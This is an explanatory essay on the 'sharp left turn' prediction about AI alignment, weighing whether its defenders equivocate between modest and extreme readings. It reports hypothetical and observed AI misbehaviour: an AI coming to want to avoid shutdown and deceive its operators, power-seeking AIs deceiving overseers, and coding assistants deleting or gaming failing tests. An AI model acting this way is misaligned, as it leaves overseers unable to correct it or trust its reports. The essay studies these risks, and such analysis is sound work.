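# Strong and weak readings of the sharp left turn, and the charge of equivocation

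## What the sharp left turn is, and what it means to call an argument equivocal

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in which an AI's abilities start to work in situations far beyond its training, while its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers want, does not carry over in the same way. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the name in a 2022 post titled *A central AI alignment problem*. Some critics think the prediction is wrong. Others object to the reasoning around it, saying that defenders argue for a modest claim, roughly that alignment may lag behind capabilities, and then draw conclusions that only an extreme claim would support. Judging this second criticism requires knowing what Soares claimed and how an equivocal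 argument differs from a merely weak one.

In this debate, capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, whatever it is trying to do. Alignment is the degree to which the system pursues what its developers intend. Either one generalizes if it keeps working in situations unlike those in training. Suppose a coding assistant has learned to write code that passes tests on small programs, and is then given a much larger one. If it can't write the code, its capabilities have failed to generalize. If it can write the code but deletes the tests that give it trouble, its capabilities have generalized but its alignment hasn't.

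### Soares's claim and the OpenMind story

Soares guesses that one team will eventually get an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training in the things it does best. That system alone would more or less threaten the whole world. He predicts that its alignment will turn out, at the same moment, to have been shallow.

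To show what this would look like from the inside, he tells a story about a fictional developer called OpenMind. The team trains AI systems in video games and simulated environments, and finds that simple training is enough to make them pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. The team also wants to be able to switch the systems off, so it trains them to let certain characters in the games, the designated operators, remove them from play. To limit their impact on their surroundings, it trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. Finally, it gives them moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent in a given situation, and they learn to answer these as well as they answer other questions. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy and that MIRI had been worrying about nothing.

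Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn. Its capabilities quickly improve outside the range of its training, and its alignment fails. It starts wanting to avoid shutdown, and to deceive the operators when that helps it do so.

OpenMind had also trained the system out of a kind of wishful thinking, in which it convinced itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that training still works in the new situations. Accurate beliefs help an AI with nearly any goal it might have, whereas letting someone switch it off helps with very few. Soares bases his explanation on this difference. He describes good thinking as an "attractor well" into which many kinds of training push a system, and says no similar well exists for the developers' goals. His main precedent is human evolution.

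OpenMind's test results were also accurate. The systems did allow removal from the games and did give the right moral answers. Soares expects AI systems to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, giving people a false sense of security. His prediction therefore includes good behaviour in early systems, which makes it awkward to test.

Soares presents the story as an illustration. He writes that he is summarizing his point instead of arguing for it, and he admits that the post may not convince anyone who hasn't gone through the counterarguments. He says that capabilities improve "quickly" and that the two changes come "in the same stroke", but he gives no number of days or years. He does say that the turn needn't involve an AI rewriting itself.

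Near the end of the post, he summarizes his position. He says that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize real well", which he predicts will happen. By default, this "ruins your ability to direct the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with something like the full breadth of human abilities). It also breaks the constraints that were supposed to keep the AGI corrigible, so that people could correct it or turn it off. He adds that a solution would either keep the system aligned through the turn or make it aligned afterwards. MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) introduced the post by quoting this summary as the description of a core obstacle to aligning AGI.

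Much of the later dispute is already present in that summary. Its first half compares how far capabilities and alignment generalize. The comparison is true if alignment generalizes badly, but it is also true if alignment generalizes rather well and capabilities generalize even better. The second half is about ruin and breakage, which do not follow from the comparison alone. To connect the two, Soares argues that a system that has become good at reaching goals has a reason to resist shutdown, whatever its goals are, and that this reason works against the training that made it accept shutdown. Whether this argument is enough is a question for later.

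In a follow-up post, Soares divided the idea more clearly into three claims: the turn comes when a system slides into the well of general capabilities, alignment doesn't generalize similarly well at that point, and the turn "seems likely" to break many of the system's existing alignment properties. The third claim is more cautious than the OpenMind story, in which alignment "predictably" breaks down.

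His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had used nearly the same sentence shortly before, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He ends item 21 by saying that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far. He makes the claim about speed separately, in item 15, where he writes that fast capability gains "seem likely" and "may" break many of the conditions that alignment depends on at about the same time. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other. The phrase "sharp left turn" makes this harder to see because "sharp" suggests speed and "left turn" suggests a change of direction, and people who use the phrase tend to accept both claims.

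Soares thinks there is a very large chance that AGI kills us. Yet he calls it flatly false that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. Alignment looks to him like a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps a bit trickier than most, but he has less hope because almost nobody is working on the hard parts. His pessimism therefore rests on a premise about what researchers are doing, as well as premises about how AI systems generalize. Anyone who claims that his argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion has to take that premise into account.

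### Equivocation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the standard definition of equivocation: an argument exploits a word or phrase that occurs at least twice, with one meaning the first time and another the second. The conclusion then seems to follow when it does not. Texas State University's teaching page *Equivocation* gives the example that noisy children are a real headache, and two aspirin will make a headache go away, so two aspirin will make noisy children go away.

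The aspirin argument fools nobody, because "headache" obviously changes its meaning. An argument is harder to judge when every premise sounds reasonable, as in an example the philosopher Tom Stoneham discusses in *On Equivocation* (2003): equality between all people is impossible, because people unavoidably differ; socialism presupposes equality between all people; therefore socialism is mistaken. The first premise is plausible if "equality" means that everyone ends up the same, and the second if it means that everyone deserves the same treatment. According to Stoneham, we can't tell from the words alone whether a person who argues this way equivocates; we have to find out what her reasons are. If she can support both premises while "equality" keeps a single meaning, she doesn't equivocate. She does if her reasons for one premise work only on one meaning and her reasons for the other work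 only on the other.

Stoneham's account differs a little from the textbook one. For Stoneham, an equivocator intends one meaning throughout, and her argument is logically valid on that meaning. It may even have true premises and a true conclusion. But she lacks reasons for all of the premises at once, so she gives her listeners no ground to accept the conclusion. On either account, the way to resolve an equivocation is to fix one meaning and ask what supports each premise under it.

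His account has two consequences for the sharp left turn. First, someone who supports every premise under a single meaning does not equivocate, however bad the support. Critics who find an argument for sudden failure unconvincing have found a weak argument, which is a different complaint from equivocation and usually a more useful one. Second, a person can equivocate in a single assertion, by meaning it in one sense while having reasons that support it only in another. "There will be a sharp left turn" could be such an assertion, if the speaker means a sudden collapse and has evidence only that alignment training is less robust than one would like.

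### Motte-and-bailey

Critics who suspect this kind of slippage often call it a motte-and-bailey. Someone who argues this way advances a bold claim, defends only a safer one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), which attacks certain habits of postmodernist writing. In a medieval motte-and-bailey castle, people wanted to live in the bailey, which was pleasant land protected only by a ditch. When attackers pressed hard, they withdrew to the motte, a dark, damp stone tower on a mound that was easy to hold, and they moved back out when the attackers gave up. Shackel's bailey stands for a position that its holders want but can only lightly defend, and his motte for the dull, safe position they retreat to under criticism.

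The simplest version relies on a single ambiguous sentence. Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex helped popularize Shackel's term, gives the example "reality is socially constructed" in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). The safe meaning is that people experience the world through their society's categories, so that one person sees blue where someone from another culture sees green. The exciting meaning, as Shackel roughly puts it, is that we make the truth and the world themselves, and so could have made them otherwise.

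In a later note on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Shackel objects to calling a motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a form of equivocation. A fallacy is a bad argument, he points out, whereas a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, some safe and some bold. Someone can move from the bold claims to the safe ones without any word changing its meaning, since the two may be worded quite differently. Someone using the doctrine commits a fallacy when they offer the arguments for the safe claims as though they supported the bold ones. Shackel calls the crudest form of this "Motte, therefore Bailey".

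The distinction matters when one person advances the bold claim and another defends the safe one. Neither has committed a fallacy, because there is no single argument that contains both claims. But Shackel holds that if both people profess the same doctrine, critics can still fault the doctrine, as well as the believers who advance its bold part while relying on others to defend the safe part.

Calling a claim a bailey also assumes that it is hard to defend, since that is part of Shackel's definition. Someone who holds a safe claim and a bold one, and has good separate arguments for the bold one, simply holds two claims. So before calling the strong version of the sharp left turn a bailey, a critic has to show on other grounds that it is unsupported.

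### A test for the charge

Together, Stoneham's account and Shackel's warning imply that the charge of equivocation holds against an author only if the same author supports one claim, draws a conclusion that needs a stronger one, and gives no separate argument for what the stronger claim adds.

Suppose someone shows that alignment training carries over to new situations less well than capabilities do, and concludes that the first AI able to seize power will kill everyone. The conclusion doesn't follow from that alone, because alignment might still carry over well enough, or developers might notice the trouble in time and fix it. If the author says nothing about either possibility, the charge of equivocation holds. If she argues that nobody will have time to fix anything, the charge fails, even if her argument is poor, and the sensible next step is to discuss how much time there would be.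 It would also be unfair to accuse anyone of equivocation on the basis of one short text. Soares says in his post that it leaves out much of the argument, so a critic has to look at what he wrote elsewhere before deciding that the argument doesn't exist.

Two people who mean different things by "sharp left turn" are not equivocating if each keeps to one meaning. In a discussion under Steven Byrnes's review *Sharp Left Turn Discourse*, one reader says the phrase makes him picture something getting out of control overnight. He argues that more computing power brings only slow improvement, so each model will be just a little better than the last, and alignment methods that work on one should mostly work on the next. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that he means the change from AI systems that need humans to supply new data and training to systems that can keep learning on their own.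 This doesn't have to happen overnight, and he mentions a transition of maybe a couple of years. They talk past each other for several rounds because the reader is objecting to a claim about speed that Byrnes isn't making, but each uses the phrase in the same sense throughout.

Under Shackel's proviso about shared doctrines, the charge can also be made against a group. This requires evidence that the members accept the same doctrine, and a common phrase or employer is only weak evidence of that. Even MIRI, when it recommended Soares's post in its newsletter, attributed to "Nate's model" the view that very little work was going into the problem.

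## Five readings, from a temporary lag to a sudden breakdown

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, found Soares's account of the sharp left turn "a bit vague". She says in the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin* that it sounded concerning, but when her team discussed it, people interpreted it differently. She also thought it lacked a mechanism, because Soares pointed to human evolution without explaining how the same thing would happen inside a machine learning system. The team had a practical reason to clarify the idea, because if the turn was likely enough, they should devote more of their research to dealing with it.

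People use "sharp left turn" for claims that range from a temporary lag in alignment to a sudden collapse. Krakovna's team broke the idea into parts, which makes it easier to see what each claim includes.

### Krakovna's three claims

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the threat model, the account of how the harm would come about, into three claims.

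Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalize far, meaning that some AI system will perform well in many domains its developers never trained or tuned it for. The threat model depends on this because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so the AI would have to do it with abilities it learned for other purposes. Capabilities could generalize this far if, for instance, the AI starts doing useful thinking outside its training process, much as human culture develops outside genetic evolution and faster than it. The AI might write documents to itself, for example. Its knowledge would then grow until it reached some critical point, and an alignment scheme that seemed to work before that point would fail after it.

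The threat model also includes two optional claims, which would increase the danger. Claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* points out that frontier AI systems have had an uneven mixture of capabilities, which is some reason to doubt this. Claim 1b is that capabilities will generalize in a discrete jump rather than continuously. This could happen even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose an AI is getting better at many things but one missing skill holds them all back. The AI might not yet understand, say, that it is an AI in training, or how its developers test and deploy it. Once it does, it can use this knowledge in its plans, and abilities it already had become much more effective.

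Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that worked before the transition will fail during it, so developers will need qualitatively different ones. Claim 3 is that people can't intervene to prevent the transition or to make the AI aligned through it. They might not notice the change, because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention, or they might notice but not make enough progress on alignment in time. Neither case requires a jump, since people can overlook a slow change and a few years might be too short to solve a hard research problem.

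Krakovna's list in the interview is slightly different. Its first claim is a "rapid phase transition in capabilities", which she contrasts with gradual improvement where the system always resembles its previous version. This feature was optional in the post but is part of the core in the interview. Someone who knows only the interview would therefore think that evidence of gradual progress refutes the threat model, rather than just an optional part of it.

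### The five readings

The mildest reading, the lag reading, is that alignment improves more slowly than capabilities for a time and may catch up. This is a reconstruction, since nobody defines the sharp left turn this way. The reader who objected to Byrnes in the discussion of *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* comes close to describing such a world, though he offers it as a reason for optimism. He expects developers to gain experience with each generation of models and to add whatever turns out to be missing to the training data, or to the document that specifies how the model should behave. If developers fixed each new kind of misbehaviour about as soon as the ability behind it appeared, over several generations of models, that would count against the lag reading. The delay between an ability appearing and the fix is easier to measure than the lag itself, because capabilities and alignment have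 no common unit.

On the asymmetry reading, what makes capabilities generalize does not, by default, make alignment generalize too. This reading comes from a footnote to *A central AI alignment problem*, where Soares writes of AI minds that "that which makes them generally intelligent, does not make them motivated by your objectives". The words "by default" leave room for developers to make alignment generalize through separate work. The reading would be much less plausible if developers trained an AI further purely to improve an ability such as engineering, and as a result it repeatedly respected their intentions better in unfamiliar situations. They would have to look at what the AI did and not only at what it said, since Soares says that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way.

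On the raised-requirement reading, alignment gets no worse, but a level that was good enough for a weak AI is not good enough for one that could take over. The closest source is *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It gives three reasons. More capable AIs are more likely to be badly misaligned, people will give them more access and independence, and they are better at acquiring power or causing problems. The second and third reasons would apply even if the first were false, and together they amount to the raised-requirement reading. Redwood Research accepts all three, however, so the version in which alignment gets no worse is again a reconstruction. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "mostly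 aligned" AIs needn't lead to mostly okay outcomes.

One could test this reading by looking at what happens when companies give a new AI far more access and independence than its predecessor had. If the new AI misbehaved at the same rate and the harm didn't grow, that would be evidence against the reading, but only weak evidence while the AI was still incapable of taking over.

According to the breakdown reading, alignment methods that worked before stop working during the transition, however fast this happens. This is Claim 2 in Krakovna's list, and the third claim in Soares's follow-up post is close to it. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Sharp Left Turn* similarly defines the term as an AI becoming able to work in many new domains during training, while the alignment it showed earlier doesn't extend to them. The entry doesn't mention speed.

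A review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, rejects the idea that the turn is just the observation that capabilities generalize more than alignment. The reviewer thinks Soares had a specific process in mind. Early in training, a neural network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Training rewards performance, and a more unified agent performs better, so training pushes the network towards becoming one. But the unified agent stores its goals differently, and it could perform equally well with many different goals, so nothing in the training pressure makes it keep the ones the loose collection had. The process could be gradual or sudden. The reviewer admits to neither having worked on the problem nor understanding it well, so the review is better evidence of what defenders mean than of what happens in real networks.

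The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) describes a more ordinary cause of breakdown. Many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same, so they don't suit a model that keeps learning after release. If developers test such a model in January, it may have changed so much by June that the results no longer apply. This can happen without a jump in capabilities. The breakdown reading would be false if the old methods, unchanged, kept AIs doing what their developers wanted throughout the transition.

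The sudden-breakdown reading adds that the breakdown comes with a jump in capabilities too fast for people to respond to. Soares's 2022 post comes closest to stating this. He writes that capabilities "leap forward", and he considers the objection that somebody else would already have a slightly worse AI that keeps any single system from taking control of the future. He answers that humans departed sharply from the trends in what animals could do, on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, which is an argument for a discontinuity. He doesn't say how long people would have to respond, so the reading is partly a reconstruction. It combines Claims 1b and 2 with the first path of Claim 3. A series of intermediate AI systems would count against it if they showed the same failures in milder forms, early enough for developers to fix them.

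The strong reading is that a sudden breakdown is nearly certain under present methods. A modest reading is the lag or the asymmetry reading alone, with no claim about suddenness or near-certainty.

### A weaker breakdown and DeepMind's consensus

In a later review of the 2022 post, Krakovna still endorses the division into claims but distinguishes a strong and a weak version of Claim 2, the breakdown reading. In the strong version, which she attributes to the sharp left turn, existing techniques are fundamentally inadequate for the transition to more powerful systems. In the weak version, techniques fail to apply to more powerful systems in some way. For example, tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning might miss deception that better tools of the same kind would have caught.

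Krakovna draws this distinction to compare the sharp left turn with the "consensus" threat model that she and other members of DeepMind's safety team had developed. The team had reviewed the published threat models and then asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if it did cause one.

They answer with two technical causes. One is specification gaming, in which the feedback during training rewards behaviour that a competent, well-motivated AI would not choose. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the AI meets situations unlike its training and competently pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests could be an example of either. If its trainers rewarded it for passing tests and overlooked the deletions, it learned to game the specification. If it had no chance to delete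 tests in training and starts doing so afterwards, its goal has misgeneralized. Goal misgeneralization is an example of the asymmetry reading within a single system, since the AI's skills carry over to the new situation and the intended goal does not.

In this model, either cause leads to an AI that seeks power, because power makes it easier to achieve whatever goal it has. The AI deceives the people overseeing it, and they fail to stop it.

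According to Krakovna, the consensus model needs Claim 1 and Claim 3 but not Claims 1a and 1b, and it needs only the weak form of Claim 2. Some failure of technique seems necessary, because otherwise people would notice the deceptive reasoning. But she expects that most ways this could happen would not involve fundamentally inadequate techniques. The sharp left turn is then a special case of a broader danger, so someone can reject it and still worry about the rest.

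The team considered what would most likely cause a catastrophe if one occurred, and said explicitly that this was independent of how likely a catastrophe is. The consensus model therefore can't support any particular level of pessimism.

### Byrnes's definition

Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the arrival of AI systems that can keep learning on their own. *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* illustrates this open-ended autonomous learning with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. Byrnes thinks progress like this comes from generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old ones.

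The second ingredient is easy for an AI when something outside it can check the results. A chess program can determine who won, and software called a proof assistant can check whether a formal proof is correct. Law, military strategy and philosophy have no such check. People make progress there partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are sound and fit together, which improves with practice. Success in formal mathematics would therefore not show that an AI has gone through Byrnes's turn, because he is looking for an AI that can do this in any domain.

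When Byrnes wrote the review, he thought publicly available models did not have all the ingredients. He granted that they could often tell a good idea from a bad one. But a person who spots a mistake can correct their knowledge permanently, whereas a model could accumulate corrections only within its context window (the limited text it can consider at once) or when its developers retrained it.

Byrnes thinks this matters for alignment because such an AI would create new situations for itself. Humans have roughly the same brains as 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons and created choices their ancestors never faced. An AI that kept learning would likewise find ideas and options that nobody considered when training or testing it. He leans pessimistic about whether its good motives would survive this, but does not consider failure certain.

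The transition might happen in a single training run with a better learning algorithm, but Byrnes thinks it will more likely be slower, taking perhaps a couple of years. His "cynical expectation" is that people will squander that time. He doubts Krakovna's Claim 1b but fears that Claim 3 is true.

By 2026 researchers were arguing about whether language models could already learn in this way, or soon would. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that real understanding has to be in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can't come from its context window. He proposes an experiment that he says nobody has done. Researchers would train a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks and see whether it can extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail because its weights would stay the same. However many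 notes it wrote, it would come to the textbooks and its own notes "with fresh eyes" at every step.

One commenter replies that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, which would let it grasp a new concept quickly on the next reading. The commenter thinks continued scaling might plausibly produce this skill, and adds that an AI might be able to automate AI research without learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Another commenter points to a method from the company Sakana that quickly turns documents into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes thinks this is a cool idea but not what he means by continual learning.

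Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, from a 2026 machine learning conference, still describes deployed language models as mostly static. So two people who accept Byrnes's definition can disagree about whether his turn has started, depending on whether they count a model that learns from its own notes. Still, researchers can test for what his definition describes, which is harder to do with the older phrase "once capabilities start to generalize real well."

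### Which readings entail which

The logical relations between the five readings are less tidy than a ranking from weakest to strongest suggests. Working them out requires distinguishing a failure of alignment methods from a failure of alignment, because the first need not involve the second. An AI that already wanted what its developers wanted would have a reason to preserve that goal as it became more capable, even if they could no longer check or correct the AI. Defenders of the breakdown reading normally assume that the AI's alignment gets worse when the methods fail, and the table is based on the same assumption.

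| If this reading is true, is the reading in the column true? | Lag | Asymmetry | Raised requirement | Breakdown | Sudden breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | – | not necessarily | not necessarily | not necessarily | not necessarily |
| Asymmetry | not necessarily | – | not necessarily | not necessarily | not necessarily |
| Raised requirement | not necessarily | not necessarily | – | no | no |
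| Breakdown | yes | yes | no | – | not necessarily |
| Sudden breakdown | yes | yes | no | yes | – |

The lag and asymmetry readings are independent. Alignment could lag because companies spend too little on it, even if it would generalize well once they tried. And if alignment doesn't generalize by default, a company could still keep it level with capabilities by working harder on it.

A breakdown implies both a lag and an asymmetry, but the reverse does not hold. If alignment gets worse while capabilities improve, then alignment has fallen behind, at least for a time, and whatever extended the capabilities to new domains evidently didn't extend alignment too. Evidence for the asymmetry reading makes a sudden breakdown somewhat more credible, because it rules out one way the prediction could be wrong. It doesn't show that existing methods will fail, or that they will fail quickly.

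The raised-requirement reading doesn't belong on the ladder. Alignment gets no worse on this reading, so it conflicts with the breakdown reading, on which alignment does get worse. The two are easy to confuse because "the method stopped working" can describe both. *Alignment solutions for weak AI don't necessarily scale* gives a borderline example. Developers can stop a weak AI from explaining how to build a bomb by erasing what it knows about explosives, since it can't do the research to work out the missing knowledge, but a stronger AI might be able to. The erasure would still remove as much knowledge as before, so in one sense the method would still work, but it would no longer achieve its purpose. Anyone who says that alignment methods will stop working should say which of these they mean.

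### Speed, severity and probability

On the strong reading, the transition is fast, the loss of alignment is severe, and both are nearly certain. Speed, severity and certainty are separate scales, and a view can be high on one and low on another. Byrnes expects a fairly slow transition but is still worried about how it ends. A transition could also be fast but mild, such as an overnight jump after which an AI was a bit less reliable at following instructions.

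Speed is also relative. Two years is slow compared with a training run, but it may be fast compared with the time researchers need to invent a new alignment method or governments need to agree on a rule. So even a gradual turn may not leave time to respond.

Estimates of risk often combine severity and probability into a single number. Redwood Research guesses that AIs that make AI research and development three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, if their developer made no special effort against hidden misalignment. Its guess rises to about 5% for AIs that make this work ten times as fast, and to 25% for AIs just able to automate it completely. Redwood describes these figures as very uncertain. The estimated risk grows a hundredfold with capabilities without assuming a sudden breakdown, and even the highest figure is far from near-certainty.

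It is hard to be nearly certain of a prediction with several parts. Suppose someone gives 90% to Claim 1b, 90% to Claim 2 if Claim 1b is true, and 90% to Claim 3 if both are. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To be 95% confident in all three, they would need to be more than 98% confident, on average, at each step. The total risk of catastrophe could still be higher than 73%, because a slow breakdown or a raised requirement might also end in disaster, but those possibilities don't make a sudden breakdown more likely.

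## The charge that modest premises carry extreme conclusions

Most critics of the sharp left turn are worried about advanced AI themselves. Many of them work on AI safety, and they accept that alignment might fail to keep up with capabilities. They object, for different reasons, to the step from there to near-certain catastrophe. The mildest complaint is that Soares and Yudkowsky are overconfident. A more serious one is that their conclusion depends on a sudden jump in capabilities that they don't argue for. Only a few critics say that Soares and Yudkowsky switch between two claims, which is what equivocation would require.

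### Shah and Ngo on confidence

Shortly after his post on the sharp left turn, Soares surveyed other researchers' plans for alignment and argued that most didn't address the problem. He included an imaginary conversation with a character who stood in for both Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind. The character suggests that some clever idea might make the problem easy, and concludes that he doesn't see why Soares is worried. Ngo and Shah both replied and corrected that line.

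Ngo wrote that he shared Soares's reasons for worry but didn't see why Soares was so confident. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and considered many other possibilities plausible. Soares had said that the clever ideas he had looked at would predictably fail. Ngo answered that unexpected ideas are the ones nobody has considered yet, and admitted that this made his own position hard to falsify. He also thought there might be more leeway than Soares allowed, because he was unsure how far past human level the turn would come. If it came well past that level, researchers could get a lot of help from capable AIs first.

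A 20% chance of disaster is a strong reason to try to prevent it, and Ngo did want more people to work on scenarios where alignment is hard. But Soares had written that alignment would "predictably" fail to generalize, and someone who gives that view a 20% chance of being right thinks it is probably wrong.

Shah restated the view as two claims to show where he disagreed. The first is that general capabilities have roughly one natural structure, so nearly any AGI that people build without a deep understanding of intelligence will have it. The second is that, because of this, an AI will at some point switch from having everything muddled together to having clean capabilities and muddled alignment. Shah thought this switch unlikely, but conceded that if it did happen, his own approach wouldn't help much unless it succeeded wildly. His approach is, roughly, to make the people and tools overseeing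 an AI's training as good as possible at detecting problems in the AI's behavior and reasoning.

Shah then considered a slightly weaker first claim, that general capabilities can take many structures and a deadly one is only the default. In that case, he argued, stronger oversight could plausibly change which structure an AI ends up with, and his approach might work. So the argument against his approach depends on the difference between "nearly always" and "by default", which is easy to miss in a short statement of the view.

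Shah thought Soares was overconfident, but said that arguing about this rarely seemed useful. Neither he nor Ngo accused Soares of changing his meaning. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher who replied to the survey, found the idea too vague to work with, which is a different objection from equivocation.

Shah still held a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He said the arguments for catastrophic misalignment make it plausible and justify a lot of work on preventing it, but none of them makes him expect it by default. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Companies were then running it on tasks that lasted a week at most. He would expect this to produce AIs that grab short-term rewards rather than AIs with the long-term ambitions that make seizing power worthwhile.

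He also separated sudden jumps in capabilities from sudden changes in alignment, which the sudden-breakdown reading combines. He thought a surprise jump in capabilities from one model to the next was pretty unlikely, because progress had been smooth relative to the computing power and labour that went into it. He expected this to continue even if AIs took over AI research and progress became very fast in calendar time. But he thought a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot between versions, since small changes late in training can have big effects on it. If he is right, alignment could suddenly get worse without any leap in capabilities.

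### Clymer's two hopeful stories

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task. They compare their prediction to predicting that an ice cube will melt or that a lottery ticket won't win.

Josh Clymer, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), accepts that AI might take over but not that the probability is above 98%, the figure he attributes to Yudkowsky. As he understands the core argument, developers will train AIs to follow instructions on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where the AIs can't cause a disaster. Later AIs will be much more intelligent and will have options that never came up in training. One might be able to replace people with puppets that say "you are so helpful", and no reward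 in training could have taught it not to. Since the vast majority of places where such an AI might end up are incompatible with human survival, people should expect a bad outcome.

This is close to the asymmetry reading. Clymer doesn't call it completely false, but he denies that it justifies so much confidence, because he can think of two plausible ways for things to go well.

In one of them, instruction-following generalizes very far. Researchers have trained language models to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, and the models then followed instructions about programming and in other languages. If developers could build AIs as trustworthy as the most trustworthy people, they might run 10,000 of them at ten times human speed to do the remaining alignment research.

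Clymer's other story starts with AIs that only have to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take a human expert about a year. Nobody would trust these AIs with unlimited power, but developers ask them to build an AI that people can trust with two-year tasks, then ask that AI to build a better one, and so on. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following". Soares had said that no attractor well exists for developers' goals, but Clymer suggests that one might, provided each generation of AIs helps to align the next.

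One commenter objects that both stories assume the problem is already solved. Anthropic's model Claude was still cheating on hour-long programming tasks, where a program can at least check whether it changed the tests. Checking whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or helps it evade oversight is much harder. The commenter also disputes that a question that seems open deserves a middling probability. The last digit of 139!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139, must be 0 because one of those numbers is 10, but someone who hasn't thought about it might give each digit a one-in-ten chance. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found reasoning that is less clear and concise than this but about as hard to unsee.

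The factorial example does show that feeling unsure is a poor guide to how open a question is. But it works because anyone can check the proof in a few seconds, and Clymer complains that he can't find an argument like that. The commenter does offer reasons, for instance that training can only reward behaviour that somebody already recognizes as good. Clymer could accept them all as reasons to expect trouble, but he thinks the valid concerns in the book are compatible with a probability of takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

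But his hope depends on each AI in the chain being only a little smarter than the one that aligns it. If capabilities jumped far enough, nobody could align the next AI.

### Collier's missing premise

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares need such a jump and never defend it. They write that humanity will fail because it gets only one shot at the real test, and it is almost impossible to solve a hard technical problem without learning from mistakes. According to Collier, this argument holds only if earlier AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing. She says most people in the field think that AIs will get smarter while still resembling today's systems enough for present work to be useful.

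Collier finds only two sentences in the book about fast takeoff, a rapid rise from below human level to far above it on most or all mental tasks. She doesn't think fast takeoff is obvious enough to assume without an argument. AI progress has been fast, but it has also followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate an AI's performance to the resources used to build it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent plenty of time there. He told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, and thinks that without a "radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

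She also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares use today's AIs as evidence only when it suits them. They argue that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, so nobody can write in the right values. One of their examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage. They don't mention that developers have since made behaviour like Sydney's very rare. Collier expects them to reply that these fixes won't work on much more capable AIs, and she would agree. But they would then need to explain why Sydney's misbehaviour is evidence about those AIs if the success of the fixes isn't.

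One possible explanation is that failure at an easy task can be better evidence than success about whether someone can do a harder one. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool certainly can't swim the English Channel, but being able to swim a length doesn't show that they can. Sydney is an awkward example, however, because developers did eventually succeed.

Collier connects this to the sharp left turn. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to write AIs by hand, yet he reached the same conclusion, because he thought an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. She says that Soares, at least, still believed this argument in 2022. If the argument is sound, the danger comes from the nature of superintelligence, and it hardly matters how developers build AIs today.

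In an earlier version of her review, Collier went further and claimed that the whole book depends on an intelligence explosion, or FOOM, in which AIs keep building better AIs until a single one exceeds all of humanity combined. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the core arguments don't need this. He pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself very much until humanity has already lost control. In the comments on his post, Collier agreed that she had chosen the most extreme formulation and that it wasn't accurate. She still holds that the scenario makes sense only with a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the AIs before it.

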